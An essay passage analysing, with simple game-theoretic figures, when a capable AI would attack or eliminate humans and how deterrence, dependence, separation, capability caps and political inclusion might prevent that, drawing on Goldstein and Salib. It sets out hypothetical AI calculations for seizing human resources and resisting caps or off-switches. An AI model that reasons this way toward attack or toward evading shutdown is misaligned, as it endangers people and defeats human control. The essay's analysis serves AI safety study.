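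A little dependence isn't enough. If the AI loses only a fifth of the value without human technicians, it still gets 4,000 by attacking, so it attacks. It also doesn't help if only humans are dependent. Suppose humans rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would leave them with 2,500. They would prefer peace, but if the AI can still get 4,000 by attacking, they know it will attack. They then attack as well, to get 1,000 instead of nothing.

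Whether an AI would gain from attacking humans also depends on which humans it faces. The first very capable AI will probably face a particular company rather than humanity as a whole. While the AI relies on that company for hardware and maintenance, destroying the company would cut off both, and a rival company's AI might take its place. Once it has other suppliers and copies of itself elsewhere, an attack becomes more attractive. The safest period may therefore come early, when people feel the least need to use that time to build lasting institutions.

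Humans could try to prolong the AI's dependence on them. They could design data centres that need people for certain repairs, or release computing power in instalments that stop if the AI breaks its agreements. But a company that replaced its repair staff with robots would save money, and a state that did so could build faster than its rivals. Competition would erode the dependence even if every company and state preferred to keep it.

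### The price of tolerance

An AI might also put up with humans it doesn't need, simply because getting rid of them isn't worth the risk. Suppose an AI holds 99 units of resources out of 100, humans hold the last one, and the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. Seizing the last unit carries a probability *r* of losing everything. The AI therefore attacks if

(1 − *r*) × 100 > 99,

which means that *r* must be below 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, seizing the unit is worth 99.5 to the AI and it goes ahead. At 2%, seizing it is worth only 98, so the AI leaves humans alone.

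An AI that is fully satisfied with 50 units has no reason to try, even at zero risk, because it already has more than it can use. In an intermediate case, the AI values resources at the square root of their amount. The hundredth unit then adds less than earlier ones, and a risk of just over 0.5% is enough to deter it.

Humans could deter an AI from attacking even if they couldn't win a war against it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an unreliable off-switch would help, as would an emergency system that cripples the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacks. Losing these chips would hurt an AI badly, while most ordinary computing could continue. In the example, a system certain to destroy two units would be enough, since an attack would then leave the AI with 98. The system has to work without an order from anyone the AI could kill first, and it must not go off by accident.

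However, the more humans hold, the greater the risk needed to deter an AI from seizing it. If humans hold 40 units, the AI gains 40 by seizing them, so only a risk above 40% deters it. People also need a good deal of space. Even at Bangladesh's population density, eight billion people would take up about 4% of the world's land, and farming already uses more than 40% of the habitable part. Earth would be a small fraction of the holdings of an AI that had spread through the solar system, but such an AI would probably have to build up its industry on Earth first, when people's share would be largest and most in the way.

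The risk also has to stay high. If it falls from 2% to 0.5% as the AI gets stronger, humans lose their unit even if neither side's goals change. Rival AIs could help keep the risk high, but only while they remain strong and don't join the attack.

### The argument from ecology

Many powerful animals don't wipe out weaker ones. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch among the herds. People mostly swim away from jellyfish and ignore most species of plankton. On this view, wiping out a competitor is rare because it takes more effort than cooperating with it, avoiding it or ignoring it, and there is no particular reason to expect AIs to be different.

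In one version of the argument, avoiding people remains a better choice than killing them as an AI becomes more capable, because both become easier. Suppose eliminating humans would take an AI 50 units of effort and keeping out of their way would take 5. If the AI becomes ten times as capable, those figures fall to 5 and 0.5, and avoidance is still the better choice.

But avoidance only deals with a threat. It doesn't give the AI anything that people own. If their land is worth 10 to the AI, the figures become:

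| | Eliminate humans and take the land | Avoid humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI improves | 10 − 50 = −40 | −5 |
| After the AI improves | 10 − 5 = +5 | −0.5 |

The AI now switches from avoiding people to eliminating them, and only its ability has changed. The argument from ecology therefore works fairly well for an AI that sees people as a nuisance, but badly for one that wants what they have.

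The examples are also a biased sample because they include only species that have survived. European explorers first described Steller's sea cow in 1741, and by about 1768 hunters had killed the last ones for their meat, without any hostility toward the animals. Many other species have disappeared because people cleared a forest without thinking about what lived in it. We mostly leave plankton alone because we have little use for the places where it lives, but an AI that kept expanding would have a use for more and more places.

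### Keeping apart

If sharing territory is the problem, humans and AIs could live in different places. Goldstein cites an old observation that an aggressor in a human war can exert less force the further it is from home. This helps keep the peace between distant continents. The observation doesn't apply well to AIs, which can run on servers inside human cities and attack through a network.

Goldstein therefore suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A border would give both sides something to defend and, if war came, might confine it to one place. But the AIs would then have hardware outside human control, so humans could no longer switch them off. An AI with unlimited goals would also eventually fill the territory and want more.

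Space offers much more room than Earth, but the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that lineages spreading through it would diverge, come to fear one another and attack. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that this argument was unpersuasive and that settling space remains humanity's only long-term option.

Distance makes some causes of war worse. Suppose two lineages live four light-years apart. Each sees the other as it was four years ago, and a question takes eight years to get an answer. If one lineage doubles its strength every year, it is already 16 times as strong as it looks to the other. No court could enforce a treaty between them, and neither lineage could check what the other's latest successor wanted.

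Warning times could also be short. A weapon launched from four light years away at half the speed of light would take eight years to arrive. The light from its launch would arrive after four years, so the target would have four years to prepare. At 90% of the speed of light, the weapon would arrive after about 4.4 years, leaving the target just over five months.

A distant lineage would have little worth stealing, because carrying energy or matter home over four light-years would use up much of it. The main motive for war would therefore be fear. But striking first brings little safety against a lineage that has already spread. If it has 100 settlements and a surprise attack destroys 90, the other ten can retaliate, provided they can tell who attacked them. Two lineages with a single settlement each would be in more danger, since one strike could wipe out either one.

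Separation therefore seems most promising for lineages that have spread out and have goals that a limited territory can satisfy. Lineages with unlimited goals would keep expanding until they met, and then have to divide whatever lay between them. Humans couldn't rely on distance while they and the AIs were still on Earth.

### Goldstein's proposals

Goldstein proposes several ways to make war between humans and AIs less likely, each aimed at one cause of war. One is to measure what AIs can do, so that the two sides are less likely to disagree about who would win. He suggests developing tests of abilities that matter in war, investing in research on how AI systems work internally, and running war games that involve AIs.

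Testing AIs would cost money and take away most of their privacy, which makes it harder to treat them as partners. The tests could also be dangerous, since measuring how well an AI plans a cyberattack means having it plan one. Better information could also make a preventive attack more tempting.

Goldstein would also cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict AIs' ability to improve other AIs. This would slow the shift in power that tempts a declining side to attack, but people would forgo everything that more capable AIs would have produced, including medicines. Salib and Goldstein consider a narrower limit, which would stop AIs from getting better at work that humans still do best. They acknowledge that this too would reduce what people could gain from trade.

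A cap is also hard to enforce. A country that kept to it would fall behind one that cheated, so each would need to inspect the other's data centres. The AIs might resist it too. In Salib and Goldstein's game, stopping an AI from pursuing its goals counts as an attack, and an AI that needs to improve to reach its goal may see a permanent cap as one.

Another proposal is to make AIs more like humans. If they analysed evidence as people do, the two sides would be more likely to agree about each side's odds of winning a war. Separating civilian from military AIs would let both sides spare civilians, and AIs with bodies might share our interest in banning certain weapons. Goldstein also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that rivals publish price lists for acts of war. A list might match each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if AIs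 attacked the city.

Such a list could limit a war, but only by openly holding cities hostage. Making AIs more like humans has other drawbacks. An AI with a body needs space and materials, perhaps the same ones that people need. AIs that reason like humans may also find it easier to work with each other. Goldstein elsewhere recommends building AIs with very different architectures so that they will struggle to organise against us. It would be hard to do this while also making AIs resemble people, since they would then resemble each other.

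Goldstein's last proposal is political inclusion. Democracies almost never go to war with one another, and he reports that the pattern extends to civil wars. AIs could become citizens of existing democracies, or humans could help found a democratic AI state. He also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity, so that it is loyal to a human state and not to AIs in general. This could prevent a war between humans and AIs but make wars between human states worse, because each state would have loyal AIs to fight for it.

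Goldstein also worries about weak states, where an AI rebellion would be most likely to succeed. He suggests letting stronger states intervene in them, or having the international community promise to put down any AI revolution there. Either would reduce some countries' independence, and a government could use the threat of an AI rebellion as an excuse to invade a neighbour.

If AIs could vote, they could gain a majority by copying themselves. With enough hardware, a single AI whose copies doubled in number every hour would become a group larger than 100 million human voters in 27 hours. A fixed share of seats for AIs would prevent this, but it would also leave them a permanent minority that humans could outvote on every question, including whether to keep the AIs' property rights. A larger share would better protect those rights but weaken human control.
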